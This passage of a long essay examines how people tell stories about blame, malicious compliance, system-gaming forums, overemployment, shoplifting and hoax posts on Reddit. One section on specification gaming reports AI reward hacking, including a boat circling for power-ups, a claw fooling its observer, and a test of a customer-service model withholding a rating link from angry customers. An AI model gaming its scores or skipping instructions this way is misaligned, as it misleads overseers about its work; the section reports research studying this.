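The sentences about blame had a small effect overall, and not always the intended one. Saying that other people blamed the narrator raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Admitting to having done the same thing before also increased blame, so the employee would have reason to leave out the two years of padding. But "I don't think I did anything wrong here" raised the share of verdicts that put the narrator alone at fault by 1.9 points. In one case, a man had questioned his anxious girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea. When this denial replaced his closing question, three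 of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him.

Changing the point of view mattered more, making the models less likely to put only one side at fault and more likely to put everyone or no one at fault. Some verdicts in the poster's favour may therefore depend on the story being told in the poster's voice. Most seem more stable, since across all 11 changes the models altered only 8.9% of the verdicts that had put the other party at fault.

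The effect of point of view may be smaller than it looks, because the instructions to the models also varied with the format. In a separate test, just asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and they and their successors may not respond to a story as people do.

According to van Nuenen and Sachdeva, Cheng and colleagues ran a related experiment in which they gave models opposing versions of disputes from the forum, and the models sided with both in nearly half of the cases. The models may only have been flattering whoever was asking, but the result still shows that a sympathetic answer proves little when the judge has heard from only one person.

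Moral language seems to help posters less. Nguyen and colleagues found that posters whom readers blamed and posters whom they cleared appealed to much the same values, such as fairness and loyalty, while the top comments often focused on fewer of them. Readers apparently didn't just accept the poster's view of what was at stake. However, the study detected values by matching words on a list, and some of the same researchers warned in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) that such lists are unreliable. One list counted a 140-word post as being about authority because it contained the word "refuse".

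### The people readers blame most

Botzer and colleagues trained a program on judgments from r/AmItheAsshole to detect whether a commenter blames the person they are replying to. It was right 89% of the time on that forum. They then applied it to ten other subreddits, including advice forums and confession boards.

On the two relationship-advice forums, the program classified the top comment as blaming the poster in about 30% of posts. That is close to the average on r/AmItheAsshole, although the two figures measure different things. These rates give no evidence that people who want advice admit to more than people who want a verdict.

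Among users who had received at least 50 judgments, about 10% received almost 40% of the negative ones. Users with unusually many negative judgments wrote a larger share of the comments on r/confessions, r/TrueOffMyChest and r/changemyview, where people invite others to dispute their opinions. They wrote a smaller share on r/legaladvice.

This could mean that confession boards attract people who admit to worse conduct. But r/changemyview isn't about misconduct, and its presence on the list suggests that some of these users drew blame by arguing. The study also didn't follow posters from r/AmItheAsshole to the confession boards, so it can't show whether the same person admits more there. Botzer and colleagues didn't check whether the program worked as well outside the forum it was trained on.

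Across the ten subreddits, too, posts tended to score higher when the top comment took the poster's side. Botzer and colleagues argue that being in the right causes the higher score, because people write the post before anyone votes. But good storytelling could produce both the sympathy and the votes. Either way, a confessor who wants upvotes has some of the same reasons to look good as someone asking for a verdict.

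### What readers find out

A slanted account may still contain the facts that count against the writer. *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (2025) includes a first-person story about a classmate's celebration, whose narrator turned down the cake and refused to join the group photo, presenting both as matters of personal comfort. An annotator called the narrator unreliable for ignoring that the occasion was a celebration. The annotator could make that judgment only because the narrator had mentioned the cake and the photo. Forum posters may also reveal more through the events they describe than through their explanations.

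Michet suggests in *The "genre" of too-strange-to-be-true drama stories on Reddit* that readers enjoy speculating about what is left unsaid almost as much as discussing the story itself. On r/AmItheAsshole, they can use the INFO label to ask for missing details.

Botzer and colleagues describe two kinds of frequently blamed user. "Explainers" answer their critics one by one, insisting that what they did wasn't so bad, and usually attract more blame. This supports the prediction that anonymous posters still make excuses. "Returners" post the same situation again, hoping for a kinder response. Readers often find the earlier post and quote it back at them, as they did to one user who kept asking for advice about a partner's pregnancy. Readers can't make this connection if the poster uses a new throwaway account for each version.

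These examples come from users who received many negative judgments, so they can't show how often questions lead ordinary posters to admit something new. Counting how many INFO comments got a reply, and how many of those replies added a fact against the poster, would give a better estimate.

The question matters because most of the large studies use only the opening posts to determine what happened. In the invented example, a reader might ask whether the employee had overclaimed before, and the employee might admit in a comment to two years of padding. Researchers who had collected only the post would still record it as a quarrel about manners.

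## Malicious compliance and workplace stories

In malicious compliance, people defeat an instruction or expose its flaws by obeying it literally. An employee who is told to submit receipts and hands in a receipt for every stick of gum has not lied or made any money, so the story is easier to tell than one about a padded expense claim. People who post such stories on Reddit usually tell them with pride.

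### Work-to-rule

Groups of workers used literal obedience long before Reddit existed. In a work-to-rule protest, staff do only what their contracts require and follow every regulation, including ones that nobody normally enforces, until the work slows down. The tactic puts pressure on an employer with less disruption than a strike, and people who aren't allowed to strike can still use it.

British postal workers normally arrived an hour before their official start time, used their own uninsured cars for deliveries and carried mailbags heavier than the safety guidelines allowed. During one dispute they arrived at the official time, used only official vans and weighed the bags. Austrian postal workers normally accepted mail without weighing it if it was obviously not too heavy. When they began weighing all mail, as the rules required, unweighed mail filled the office by the second day.

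Both postal services had depended on staff bending the rules in their employer's favour. The British workers routinely ignored the weight limit, and the practice made the news only when they stopped. A collection of stories about literal obedience would therefore leave out the rule-bending that keeps a workplace running.

Bulman-Pozen and Pozen (2015), in *Uncivil Obedience*, treat work-to-rule as one example of a wider kind of protest. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, quotes the definition of uncivil obedience as strict conformity with the law that is conscientious, communicative and aimed at reform, and that "calls attention to its own formal legality" while departing from the way people expect others to follow the law. In April 1993, for example, a group of Californian motorists who opposed the 55-mile-an-hour freeway limit drove no faster than 55, which enraged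 the people around them. A highway patrol spokesman said the police could do little about it. *Civil Dissent by Obedience and Disobedience* describes the same tactic as exploiting the gap between official rules and social expectations.

Some malicious compliance wouldn't meet this definition. The motorists wanted the state to repeal the limit, and newspapers reported their plan in advance. An employee who only wants to make a manager look stupid isn't trying to reform anything, and may deny that the obedience was deliberate. Private revenge is also harder to verify, because the employee is often the only source, whereas reporters and police witnessed the freeway protest.

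### r/MaliciousCompliance and its readers

The size of r/MaliciousCompliance is uncertain. G2's *What Is Malicious Compliance?* puts its membership at more than 850,000, while Capptions, a software company, puts it at over a million and says the forum began in 2015. Both figures are probably out of date.

The forum's subject limits what people can post. G2 distinguishes malicious compliance from insubordination because the employee uses a company's policy against the company by following it. Someone who ignored a silly rule, or obeyed it without consequences, has no story for this forum. In *Chaotic working?*, the journalist Kobie describes malicious compliance as an old practice that Reddit and TikTok communities have revived in reaction to overbearing and micromanaging workplaces.

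Tellers can be proud partly because they did what a superior asked, so any damage looks like the superior's fault. In a master's thesis in psychology, *Following Orders, Forsaking Ethics*, Reed (2026) notes that employees can easily excuse the harm by saying they were following orders. On r/antiwork, another workplace forum, people who do only the minimum at work similarly answer critics by pointing out that they have met the terms of their contracts. The teller is also usually the weaker party, and readers like to see a subordinate beat a boss.

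Readers would be less impressed by someone who had misunderstood the instruction or obeyed it out of fear. This form of inverted desirability affects the motives people report more than the acts. An employee who made an honest mistake could make it a good story by claiming to have done it on purpose.

Morrison (2024), in *Malicious Compliance*, analysed posts from an online forum for these stories and found mostly negative sentiment, including anger and fear. The writers may still have been proud of what they did, since a post about a furious manager contains angry words even if the writer enjoyed the experience. But many may also have been angry or afraid when they decided to obey.

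Listverse's *Top 10 Stories of Malicious Compliance* (2021) offers "ten of the sweetest, most wish-fulfilling, most satisfying tales" from the forum. Don't Jump's *Malicious Compliance at Work*, an episode of a podcast about workplace posts on Reddit, advertises everything from petty wins to "satisfying chaos". People who learn about malicious compliance from lists and podcasts see stories that readers voted for and editors then selected, both probably looking for a good ending.

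According to UBC Sauder, a Canadian business school, its researchers collected more than 200,000 work-related Reddit posts and found that the way people describe stress at work has a big effect on how readers respond. Those responses then affected how things turned out for the posters. This suggests that people could gain by rewriting grievances as victories, though the study was about coping with stress and doesn't show that they do this.

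### One story taken apart

Popular stories often contain little that anyone could check. Pleated Jeans, a humour site, retells one from r/MaliciousCompliance about a part-time delivery worker who rode a six-wheeled bike. A new superior demanded that staff park all bikes in their designated spots. After a long shift, the worker re-parked all 60 bikes in the garage and collected six hours of overtime, and the company soon gave up the rule. Six minutes a bike is possible, but the retelling doesn't identify the company, and the site's writer made up the name "Corporate Karen" for the superior.

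GOOD's *A manager demanded his employee leave at 4 p.m. on the dot* quotes more of the original post. The poster said that 15 years earlier he had looked after a fleet of cars at a government agency. He ran errands, made small repairs and washed cars by hand, which took 45 minutes per car. His hours were flexible, so he sometimes stayed 15 minutes late to finish a car and sometimes left early. A new manager accused him of "taking advantage" and told him to finish at exactly 4:00.

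| Part of the story | What the poster reported |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Finish work at exactly 4:00 p.m. |
| Evident purpose | To stop him from using flexible hours to work less |
| Literal reading | Don't start washing a car after 3:15, because the job would run past 4:00 |
| Cost to the manager | Far fewer clean cars |
| Ending | The manager apologised and restored the flexible hours |

The story is unverified. GOOD gives no account from the manager or the agency and no record of how many cars anyone washed, and the poster was recalling events from 15 years earlier.

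Even if every detail is true, it is hard to find malice in the story. The poster wrote that after 3:15 he didn't think he had enough time to start another car, so he swept the floor or restocked the supply room instead. An employee with no grudge might have done the same. GOOD's writer calls it a "quiet form of protest", but the poster doesn't say in any of the quoted sentences that he wanted the work to suffer.

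His silence is better evidence of intent. He could have pointed out on the first day that a wash begun at 3:20 would end at 4:05, or asked permission to stay the extra five minutes. By his own account he said nothing until the manager asked why so few cars were ready, and then he repeated the manager's complaint about "taking advantage". He might have been waiting for that moment, or reluctant to argue with someone who had just accused him of cheating.

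### What the stories record well

The writer of the 4:00 story has to explain what the manager said, what the manager wanted and why the two differed, because obeying a rule is funny only to someone who knows what the rule was for. Other records of the same events would leave most of this out. A staff handbook would list the finishing time and a maintenance log would show fewer clean cars, but neither would connect the two facts.

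A story about a badly worded rule can accurately show how such a rule would fail, even if the events never happened. For example, a 45-minute job started at 3:20 can't be finished by 4:00. But a made-up story can't show how often employees take advantage of such failures.

People who tell these stories also tend to say that they understood the rule's purpose, which people who bend rules elsewhere have reason to hide. The employee asking r/AmItheAsshole about a $62 dinner that "went down as $80" wants readers to think it was a slip, but on r/MaliciousCompliance the same employee would want credit for planning it.

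When tellers describe a rule's purpose, they are still guessing what someone else had in mind. One listener told WNYC that their father had set an eleven o'clock curfew for the car, so the children brought it home and then went to meet their friends down the block. The listener offered this as malicious compliance, which assumes that the father wanted the children at home by eleven, but if he was worried only about the car, they did what he wanted.

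### What the usual plot leaves out

Morrison found three themes in the forum posts: injustice and disrespect at work, strategic compliance, and the repercussions. Together they form the typical plot, in which a boss behaves badly, the employee obeys, and the boss suffers for it. Research that doesn't rely on volunteered stories gives some idea of how far to trust this plot.

Abusive bosses may have less to do with whether people accept malicious compliance than the stories suggest. Reed surveyed 279 working adults about whether their supervisors ridiculed, blamed or belittled them, and about how acceptable they found malicious compliance. The correlation between the two was 0.06, not statistically distinguishable from zero. However, few participants had very abusive supervisors. The average abuse score was 1.43 on a scale from 1 to 5, and about 35% reported no abuse, so the survey could easily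 have missed an effect that appears only under the worst managers.

The questions may also have hidden a link to how people's bosses treat them. Respondents rated how acceptable it would be, for example, to follow company policy strictly when you dislike the company and know that customers will be unhappy. Someone with a pleasant boss can answer that just as well as someone with a cruel one. The average rating was 3.45 out of 5, but some people may have thought that following policy is acceptable whatever the motive. The rating also doesn't measure how many respondents had done this themselves.

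Unfair procedures have more support as a cause. Scanlan, who developed the questions that Reed used, found in *Sure I’ll do that, but the joke’s on you* that malicious compliance was more common among people who thought their organisation's procedures were less fair, and also among people with high hidden aggression and low open aggression. The 4:00 story fits the unfair-procedures explanation better than the cruel-boss plot. The manager changed the employee's hours after a one-sided accusation, but later listened to him and apologised. One Reddit commenter called the manager "a real unicorn", so at least that reader seems to have found a reasonable boss unusual.

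Reed also found that people who believed in obeying managers without question considered malicious compliance slightly less acceptable (a correlation of −0.16). If two employees follow an instruction exactly, their manager can't tell from that alone which of them wants it to fail.

Victories are probably over-represented as well. In the stories about the 4:00 rule and the 60 bikes, and in the one about the breast pump that WNYC took from Reddit, the person in charge gave up the rule. WNYC's listeners then contributed nine stories, and literal obedience didn't get a rule dropped in any of them. One man's teacher had told him to write "I will not misbehave" 200 times. He wrote it once and filled the other 199 lines with ditto marks, which she didn't find funny. A woman whose teacher had forbidden her to sleep in class until she finished five workbooks did them all in one night and went back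 to sleeping in class. The teacher took her to the school authorities, who could do nothing because she had followed his instruction.

Nine short anecdotes can't establish a failure rate, and some callers may have run out of time before they reached the ending. But the contrast is what we would expect if people mostly post their successes. Suppose 1,000 employees obey a silly rule to the letter, and 50 of them get it dropped while the other 950 only annoy a manager. If 1 in 5 of the successful employees and 1 in 95 of the others post about it, readers will see ten stories of each kind, so half the stories will describe successes even though only 5% of the attempts succeeded.

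Some attempts may have worse consequences than annoyance. Bulman-Pozen and Pozen argue that private law, including contract law, has stronger defences against this kind of obedience than public law. An employee may therefore be less well protected than the motorists were. In the United States, the authorities may treat a union-organised work-to-rule as a strike. An employee fired for malicious compliance might still post about it, but probably in a legal advice forum.

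Malicious compliance stories also leave little room for tricks that work only while nobody notices. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) examined how warehouse workers respond to software that manages their work. Most of their tricks were "active consenting-resistance", the researchers' term for accepting the rules while resisting the algorithms. The researchers compare these tricks to games that workers invent with little or no involvement from managers. The games give workers some control over the job but end up serving management's goals.

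In the 4:00 story, by contrast, obedience reduced output until the manager had to notice. A warehouse worker whose trick makes a shift bearable has no such moment to describe, and publishing the trick might alert a manager. Forums that teach exploits may record more of such tricks.

Employees also respond to bad instructions in ways that don't make funny stories. Steele, Spector and colleagues, in *Defiance, Compliance, or Somewhere in Between*, analysed 110 stories about supervisors who asked for something unethical. Some employees complied reluctantly, others reported the request, and others used it for their own gain. An employee who overcharged a client on a manager's orders and felt terrible would have a story for r/confession, while one who took a share of the money might tell nobody. Unethical requests differ from silly ones, but the range of responses shows how much a forum devoted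 to one kind of response leaves out.

Malicious compliance seems to appeal to people outside the forums. In Morrison's survey of 352 people, most said they would choose it over any of five other kinds of revenge, and more vengeful people were more likely to favour it. The survey measured what people would choose if they wanted revenge, and many who like the idea may never act on it. That would help to explain why the stories have so many readers.

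### Specification gaming

AI researchers describe a similar problem. In an article on reward tampering, the AI company Anthropic defines specification gaming as a model finding a way to satisfy "the letter, but not necessarily the spirit, of its training", the same contrast WNYC uses to describe r/MaliciousCompliance. In both cases, somebody wrote an instruction or set a score that left out part of what they wanted.

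The AI cases don't all involve defiance. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes early examples collected by researchers at DeepMind. In one, a boat in a virtual race sped in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing the course. In another, a digital claw meant to grab a ball hovered in front of it instead, which fooled the human observer. Neither system needed any idea of what its designers wanted. Training rewarded the behaviour, so it became more common.

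For this reason, some definitions of gaming don't require knowledge. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts an action as gaming if the model's developers or users didn't intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation. The boat's behavior meets this definition, although people wouldn't call it malicious.

One of the tests in that paper resembles an ordinary job. A language model acts as a customer-service agent for a startup called Applite, with instructions to send each customer a link at the end of the conversation so that the customer can rate its performance. Other language models play a friendly, satisfied customer and a belligerent, dissatisfied one. A model could protect its ratings by "forgetting" to send the link to the angry customer. The researchers measure this with

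gaming score = max(0, omission rate with the angry customer − omission rate with the friendly one)

If a model left out the link in 40% of angry conversations and 10% of friendly ones, its score would be 30 percentage points. Subtracting the friendly rate keeps the researchers from counting ordinary omissions as gaming. The remaining difference could still have an innocent explanation. For example, the model might have taken an angry customer's abrupt goodbye to mean the customer wanted no more messages.

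| Case | What the rule or score asked for | What the people in charge wanted | What happened | Was the intention known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car washer | Finishing at exactly 4:00 | A full day's work | He started no washes after 3:15 | Yes, by his own account |
| Racing boat | Power-ups | A completed race | It circled to collect power-ups | No sign that it was |
| Customer-service model | High ratings | A rating from every customer | It may withhold the link from angry customers | Possibly |

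The car washer understood what his manager was worried about and let the rule fail anyway. If a new employee who knew nothing about the argument had taken over and also started no washes after 3:15, the manager would have lost just as many clean cars, but it would not have been malicious compliance. Like the manager, researchers who watch only what an AI system does cannot tell defiance from ignorance of what anyone wanted, because both can produce the same behaviour.

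Researchers can ask a language model, separately from the task, what the user probably meant. A wrong answer would suggest that the model didn't understand the request, but a right one would show only that it could work out the intention, not that it had done so while acting. The experiment with an agent told to keep its gold rings comes closer to malicious compliance, but the researchers gave the agent its competing goal, whereas the car washer had his own grievance.

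Unlike malicious compliance, specification gaming produces a good score along with a poor result, so the people in charge may not notice anything wrong. In the car washer's case, the number of clean cars fell and the manager came to ask why. If the manager had only counted cars, the car washer could have gamed the count by washing twice as many badly. Some factories similarly refuse deliveries of raw materials at the end of the month to meet a target, even though customers then have to wait. People sometimes call that malicious compliance, but staff can do it without resenting anyone, simply because they care about the target.

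A system that games a specification may break even the letter of its instructions. The customer-service model that withholds the link breaks a plain instruction to get a better rating, which is closer to padding an expense claim than to handing in a receipt for gum. MIRI describes a progression from simple exploits to deliberate cheating to coordinated cyberattacks, though it reports mixed results on whether more capable models game their rewards more often. Stories from r/MaliciousCompliance are a good match for cases where a model understands a badly worded request and takes it literally. They are less like the boat, which did not intend to defy anyone, or a model that cheats and hides it.

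## Forums where gaming a system earns approval

System-gaming forums cover rewards schemes, apps, employers, exams and benefit rules. Their readers want methods they can use, so even a dull post can succeed if its method works. The best evidence is about ride-hailing drivers, people who secretly hold two full-time jobs, and shoplifters.

### What earns approval

Research on drug forums gives some idea of what people value when everyone present is breaking the law. *Online disclosure of illicit information* (Costello, Martin and Edwards, 2017) examines how people on two drug forums handle and disclose such information.

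Posts on drug forums include more than boasts and instructions. *Decoding the Narratives* (2024) sorted personal accounts from four drug subreddits into categories that included asking for information, sharing it, dependency and recovery. A study quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Information Sharing and Performance Enhancing Drugs* describes first-hand posts by steroid "veterans" as highly valued, and as the preferred source for some people who struggle to find clear information elsewhere. This gives newcomers who want the same respect a reason to claim experience they don't have.

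People can also gain standing by posting large totals, though readers can't check these the way they can test a method. Tsjeng (2014) reported that some shoplifters on the blogging site Tumblr kept a running tally of the money they had "saved", which for a few ran to thousands of dollars. This is a simple form of inverted desirability, because a larger theft counts as a better result.

### What readers can check

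In the invented post about lunches under $25, the writer said that the company didn't require receipts for them, and that they hadn't eaten most of the lunches they expensed. A colleague could look up the receipt rule and correct any mistake about it, but no reader could check whether the writer had eaten the lunches.

Suppose n readers try a method that doesn't work, and each has a chance r of reporting the failure. If they act independently, the chance that nobody contradicts the post is

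(1 − r)^n

If 50 people read about a method that doesn't work, and each has a 5% chance of complaining, the chance that nobody complains is about 8%. If the writer makes a false claim about their own past, no reader can check it, so the chance is 100%. These numbers are made up, but they show why lying about a method is riskier than lying about having used it. Being caught does the most harm to posters who want a reputation for useful advice.

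A method that works isn't proof that the poster used it, since they could have copied it from someone else. People who find a very profitable trick may also keep it to themselves, because publicity could lead the company to stop it. The methods described on a forum may therefore work without being the ones people use most.

### Ride-hailing drivers

Uber charges customers a surge fee when it has too few drivers to meet demand. In August 2017, the University of Warwick's *Uber drivers are gaming the system and even going offline en masse* described a study based on interviews with drivers in New York and London and 1,012 posts from UberPeople.net, a drivers' forum. Drivers discussed avoiding shared rides they had agreed to accept, and logging off together to create a shortage and raise fares. When one driver warned that Uber would notice, another replied that the company already knew, because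 "it happens every week". A related paper by Mohlmann and Zalmanson (2017), *Hands on the Wheel*, grouped drivers' responses to the app into guessing, resisting, switching and gaming.

Others doubted that the drivers did what they said. Uber called the behaviour "neither widespread or permissible", according to Sophos, a security company. *Your Private Driver* dismissed the study and argued that drivers had long talked about gaming surge fares but had never done it. Uber had an interest in denying the practice, but the forum posts alone couldn't show whether drivers had carried it out.

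*Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (Schröder, Storch and colleagues, 2020) examines how pricing gives drivers an incentive to log off. In its simplest model, two drivers compete for an average of D customers, where D is between 1 and 2. Each driver can stay online or briefly log off, then return to collect the higher fare before the app lowers it. If only one driver logs off, the other is certain to get a customer, and the one who logged off gets one with probability D − 1. If both stay online or both log off, each gets a customer with probability D/2.

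Suppose the basic fare is $10, the maximum surge fee is another $10, and D is 1.5. In the model, the fare is $10 if both drivers stay online, $13.33 if one logs off, and $20 if both do. The table shows what a driver can expect to earn.

| | Other driver stays online | Other driver logs off |
|---|---|---|
| Stay online | $7.50 | $13.33 |
| Log off | $6.67 | $15.00 |

Each driver does best by doing what the other does. Both earn more if both log off, but a driver who logs off alone loses money, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. When demand is higher, logging off can pay better whatever the other driver does. When demand and surge fees are low, staying online pays better even if the other driver logs off.

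Given these incentives, the driver who wrote on the forum that a mass log-off happens every week may have been reporting, boasting or recruiting. The claim gives hesitant drivers a reason to join in, whether or not it is true.

Schröder and colleagues then looked for signs of log-offs in fares. At Reagan National Airport in Washington, where earlier reports had described drivers switching off their apps together, they found short, repeated evening surges that didn't follow the passenger capacity of arriving planes. They compared this pattern with fares on 137 routes in 59 urban areas and found similar patterns in several cities, including Warsaw, Montreal and Chicago. They couldn't see which drivers were online, and they acknowledge that some of the surges may have had other causes. The results still strongly suggest that some drivers did more than talk about the practice, but they don't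 show how many.

Drivers' explanations of the app are less reliable than their reports of what they did. According to the University of Warwick, drivers didn't know how Uber calculated bonus targets, and believed that Uber gave them fewer rides as they got close to one. A driver who gets no requests on a quiet night could easily take the lack of requests as proof. *The Uber Game*, which analysed 9,355 threads from a large drivers' forum, compares drivers' resistance to playing a game and discovering its rules. When the rules are secret and luck affects the results, many drivers can test the same theory and all reach the same wrong conclusion.

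### Secretly holding two jobs

People who call themselves overemployed hold two or more remote jobs, usually without telling their employers. Their online community had about 300,000 members on Discord and Reddit when *Entrepreneur* described members celebrating one another's successes and swapping secrets for fooling their bosses. *Ethics and the overemployed*, by Favia and Sedlak, quotes one poster who earned $380,000 from two jobs at the age of 24, and another who wrote, "I am bragging here because I can't tell anyone besides my wife." Nobody could check whether the second poster's secret was true.

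Journalists have repeated even larger claims. Fortune (2025) reported that a Reddit user claimed to have started a fifth job, bringing their total income to more than $3,000 a day, and people interviewed by Fore (2026) claimed to make as much as $725,000 a year within a 40-hour week. Marketplace (2023) checked the pay stubs of a woman it called Molly, who had two overlapping jobs and was earning six figures for the first time. This confirms that at least one person held overlapping jobs, but it is little evidence for the larger claims.

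Estimates of how many people hold two full-time jobs differ enormously. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Multiple jobholders by selected characteristics* gives the official US count. *Overemployment is here* (Thier, 2023) reports a poll by the job site Monster, and ResumeBuilder published a survey titled *8 in 10 remote workers have been overemployed within the past year*.

| Source | People covered | Result |
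|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025 | All employed people in the US | 417,000 had two full-time jobs, or about 0.26% |
| Monster, January 2023 | Nearly 1,000 workers | 37% had more than one full-time job |
| ResumeBuilder, January 2023 | Over 1,000 fully remote workers | 79% had held two or more remote jobs in the past year |

Monster's figure is about 140 times the official one. ResumeBuilder's figure covers only remote workers and includes part-time jobs. About a third of the people it classed as overemployed had two or more full-time jobs.

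The official count probably misses many of the people on the forum. It defines full-time work as 35 hours or more a week, so someone who does two salaried jobs in 40 hours wouldn't qualify if they reported their hours accurately. Others may not want to tell a government interviewer about a secret job. The count also includes people who hold two jobs openly, and it varies from month to month. FRED's *Multiple Jobholders, Primary and Secondary Jobs Both Full Time* (2026) shows 473,000 in July 2026, 310,000 in October and 375,000 in November. The increase from 376,000 in 2024 to 417,000 in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that the practice is spreading.

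A different problem with Monster's poll is that people with two jobs may have hidden them. Thier reports that a member of the overemployment subreddit shared the link and warned the others about it. One commenter called it a trap, and another advised people not to admit to holding two jobs "even on an anonymous poll". They were willing to tell fellow members what they would hide from a survey, which is a good reason to think that the forum records something surveys miss. But hiding second jobs would have lowered Monster's figure, so it can't explain why the figure is so high.

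Forum membership is no better a measure. Moneywise reports that the subreddit has more than 430,000 members, which is close to the official number of people with two full-time jobs, but the similarity is probably a coincidence because people can join without having a second job. Favia and Sedlak quote a single mother who had lost a well-paid remote job and wanted to become overemployed, and a parent who planned to use about three months of leave to prepare for it.

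The forum also gives an unrepresentative picture of people with more than one job, who come across there as remote professionals with investment properties. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) examined worker profiles and found that hourly, shift-based jobs were the most common among multiple jobholders, with delivery drivers first at nearly 5%, followed by nursing assistants, customer service representatives and servers. The most frequent combination was the same job for two employers. Most multiple jobholders probably aren't hiding anything.

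### Shoplifters and forum bans

Shoplifting is plainly illegal, so people who post about it have more reason to protect themselves. Before Reddit banned r/shoplifting, the forum had more than 35,000 members who bragged and exchanged tips, according to *The Reddit community where people brag about the things they’ve shoplifted*, a Mashable article reposted by Skin-Beauty.

Many shoplifting blogs on Tumblr carried disclaimers saying they were role-play. The Daily Dot pointed out that any of the blogs could have been invented because they were anonymous, including one whose owner claimed to have stolen two live lobsters. The disclaimers don't help readers tell real thieves from people making things up, because a disclaimer is easy to add and is just as useful to a thief who fears the police.

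Store-security staff seem to take at least some of the material seriously. According to Input's *Inside the subreddit dedicated to busting shoplifters*, members of r/LossPrevention, a 55,000-member forum for such staff, monitored Reddit's pro-shoplifting community to improve their work. They would have little reason to do this if all the methods were invented. But they only need to know whether a method could work in their shop, not whether the person who posted it had stolen anything.

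There is little evidence about what happens after a forum is banned. An anonymous commenter in *Nice going Reddit*, discussing one shoplifting forum, recalled that Reddit had banned another like it "a few years ago". LifeRaft, a security company, lists Raddle, TikTok, Telegram and Tumblr as other places where shoplifters gather. Together, these sources suggest that some of the talk moved or continued elsewhere, but neither compares how much there was before and after the ban, or measures whether people stole less.

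A ban could also change which posters researchers are able to study. Suppose a shoplifting forum has 900 posters who stole once and 100 who steal every week. If 90% of the first group and 20% of the second stop posting after a ban, the successor forum will have 90 one-time thieves and 80 weekly thieves. The share of weekly thieves rises from 10% to 47% without anyone stealing more often.

If sites generally ban the most serious subjects first, what stays public across forums will probably lean towards minor rule-bending. Reddit removed r/shoplifting but allows people to discuss secret second jobs, which may get them fired but usually won't get them arrested. If researchers found few posts about theft on Reddit, that would reflect the site's policy as much as its users' conduct.

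### How members justify it

In 1957 the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza proposed that young offenders mostly accept society's rules but use excuses to make exceptions for themselves. They described five such excuses, which they called techniques of neutralization. The shoplifting example below comes from a blogger quoted in Bustle, and the others come from posts that Favia and Sedlak collected.

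| Technique | The excuse | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | I couldn't help it | A shoplifter blames past trauma and mental problems |
| Denial of injury | Nobody was harmed | A worker with three jobs is still getting the work done |
| Denial of the victim | They deserved it | A company laid off a man after 20 years |
| Condemnation of the condemners | My critics are worse | Corporations would hurt anybody for a few extra dollars |
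| Appeal to higher loyalties | I did it for someone else | Extra jobs paid for a mother's chemotherapy |

"The firm deserves it" is a denial of the victim. This excuse may come more easily when people deal with software instead of a manager. One of the Uber researchers said drivers felt they were "working for a system rather than a company". *Justifying the unjust*, a thesis on theft at self-checkouts, argues that shoppers find it easier to justify stealing when machines replace human oversight.

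Later criminologists added "everyone does it" to the original five techniques of neutralization, the justifications people use for breaking rules. Forum members have a particular reason to believe it, because they read about other people doing it every day. Someone who sees 20 posts a day from people with two jobs may think the practice is common, even if those 20 are a tiny share of all workers.

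The argument that "the rule is stupid" fits the theory less well. Sykes and Matza were explaining people who accept a rule but want an exception to it, and someone who thinks employers have no right to forbid a second job sees nothing to excuse. One poster quoted by Favia and Sedlak says, "Don't think it's wrong." People who feel no guilt would still hide a second job if they could be fired for it, so the forum's tips on avoiding detection are weak evidence for Favia and Sedlak's view that members know deep down that overemployment is unacceptable.

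Stated reasons can also change with the audience. The blogger in Bustle, annoyed at appearing on a list of shoplifters, insisted that a post about deserving nice things was a joke and that trauma was the real cause. The Prindle Institute describes Tumblr shoplifters who cite the thrill, hardship, or feminist and anti-capitalist theory. Diggit Magazine's *Lifting* quotes another who introduced herself as a "broke minor with expensive taste", which mentions hardship but makes it sound less like need.

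The poster who paid for chemotherapy gives mixed reasons too. The post also lists two sports cars, a four-bedroom house and almost $80,000 in savings. On r/AmItheAsshole the writer might have left out the cars because they weaken the excuse, but on the overemployment forum the cars are part of the success. Writers may therefore give a fuller account of their motives to readers who approve of the result, even if they exaggerate the sums.

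Sykes and Matza thought that people use these excuses before they break a rule, and that this makes it easier to go ahead. Most people post on forums afterwards, so their posts can't show whether an excuse led to the act or came later. The single mother who wanted to become overemployed is an exception, because she explained her need for the money before she had found the jobs. Researchers could test the theory by following people like her and checking whether those who post a justification first are more likely to go through with it.

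## Invented, embellished and machine-written posts

Several people have admitted making up popular stories on Reddit's advice and judgment forums. Their admissions help explain why people invent posts and how readers respond, but they can't show how common invented posts are, because most people who get away with a hoax have no reason to confess.

Such hoaxes are much older than Reddit. *Dear Internet, Am I the Asshole?* (Reagle, 2025) traces them to 1693, when Elkanah Settle wrote to an early advice paper, *The Athenian Mercury*, under a false name. The editors printed his made-up quotations with thanks, and he revealed the trick two months later. In a 1991 survey, most newspaper editors believed they often received bogus submissions.

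### People who admitted inventing posts

A woman who calls herself CartoonsHateHer told MEL Magazine that she made up a viral r/AmItheAsshole post about a bride who sorted her wedding guests into Harry Potter school houses. Her book, *The Troll Handbook*, recounts 77 hoaxes across 16 subreddits, according to Reagle. She wrote that she posted them to make herself, her friends and her family laugh.

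After 10 to 15 years she also wanted credit. A sports podcast had read out one of her stories, about a boyfriend who talked in internet slang, without knowing she had made it up. She began to claim her posts in public, which won her a following and buyers for her book. But people also started tagging her whenever a story looked suspicious.

A college student who gives her name only as Chelsey came closer to running an experiment. She studied the 50 most popular posts of all time on r/relationship_advice, then wrote her own from throwaway accounts, hoping to get at least 1,000 upvotes and spread some happy endings. Her gentler stories failed. Hardly anyone read one about a boyfriend afraid of a small dog. She spent more than an hour planning another, about a divorced couple who met again on a dating app, and it got four comments.

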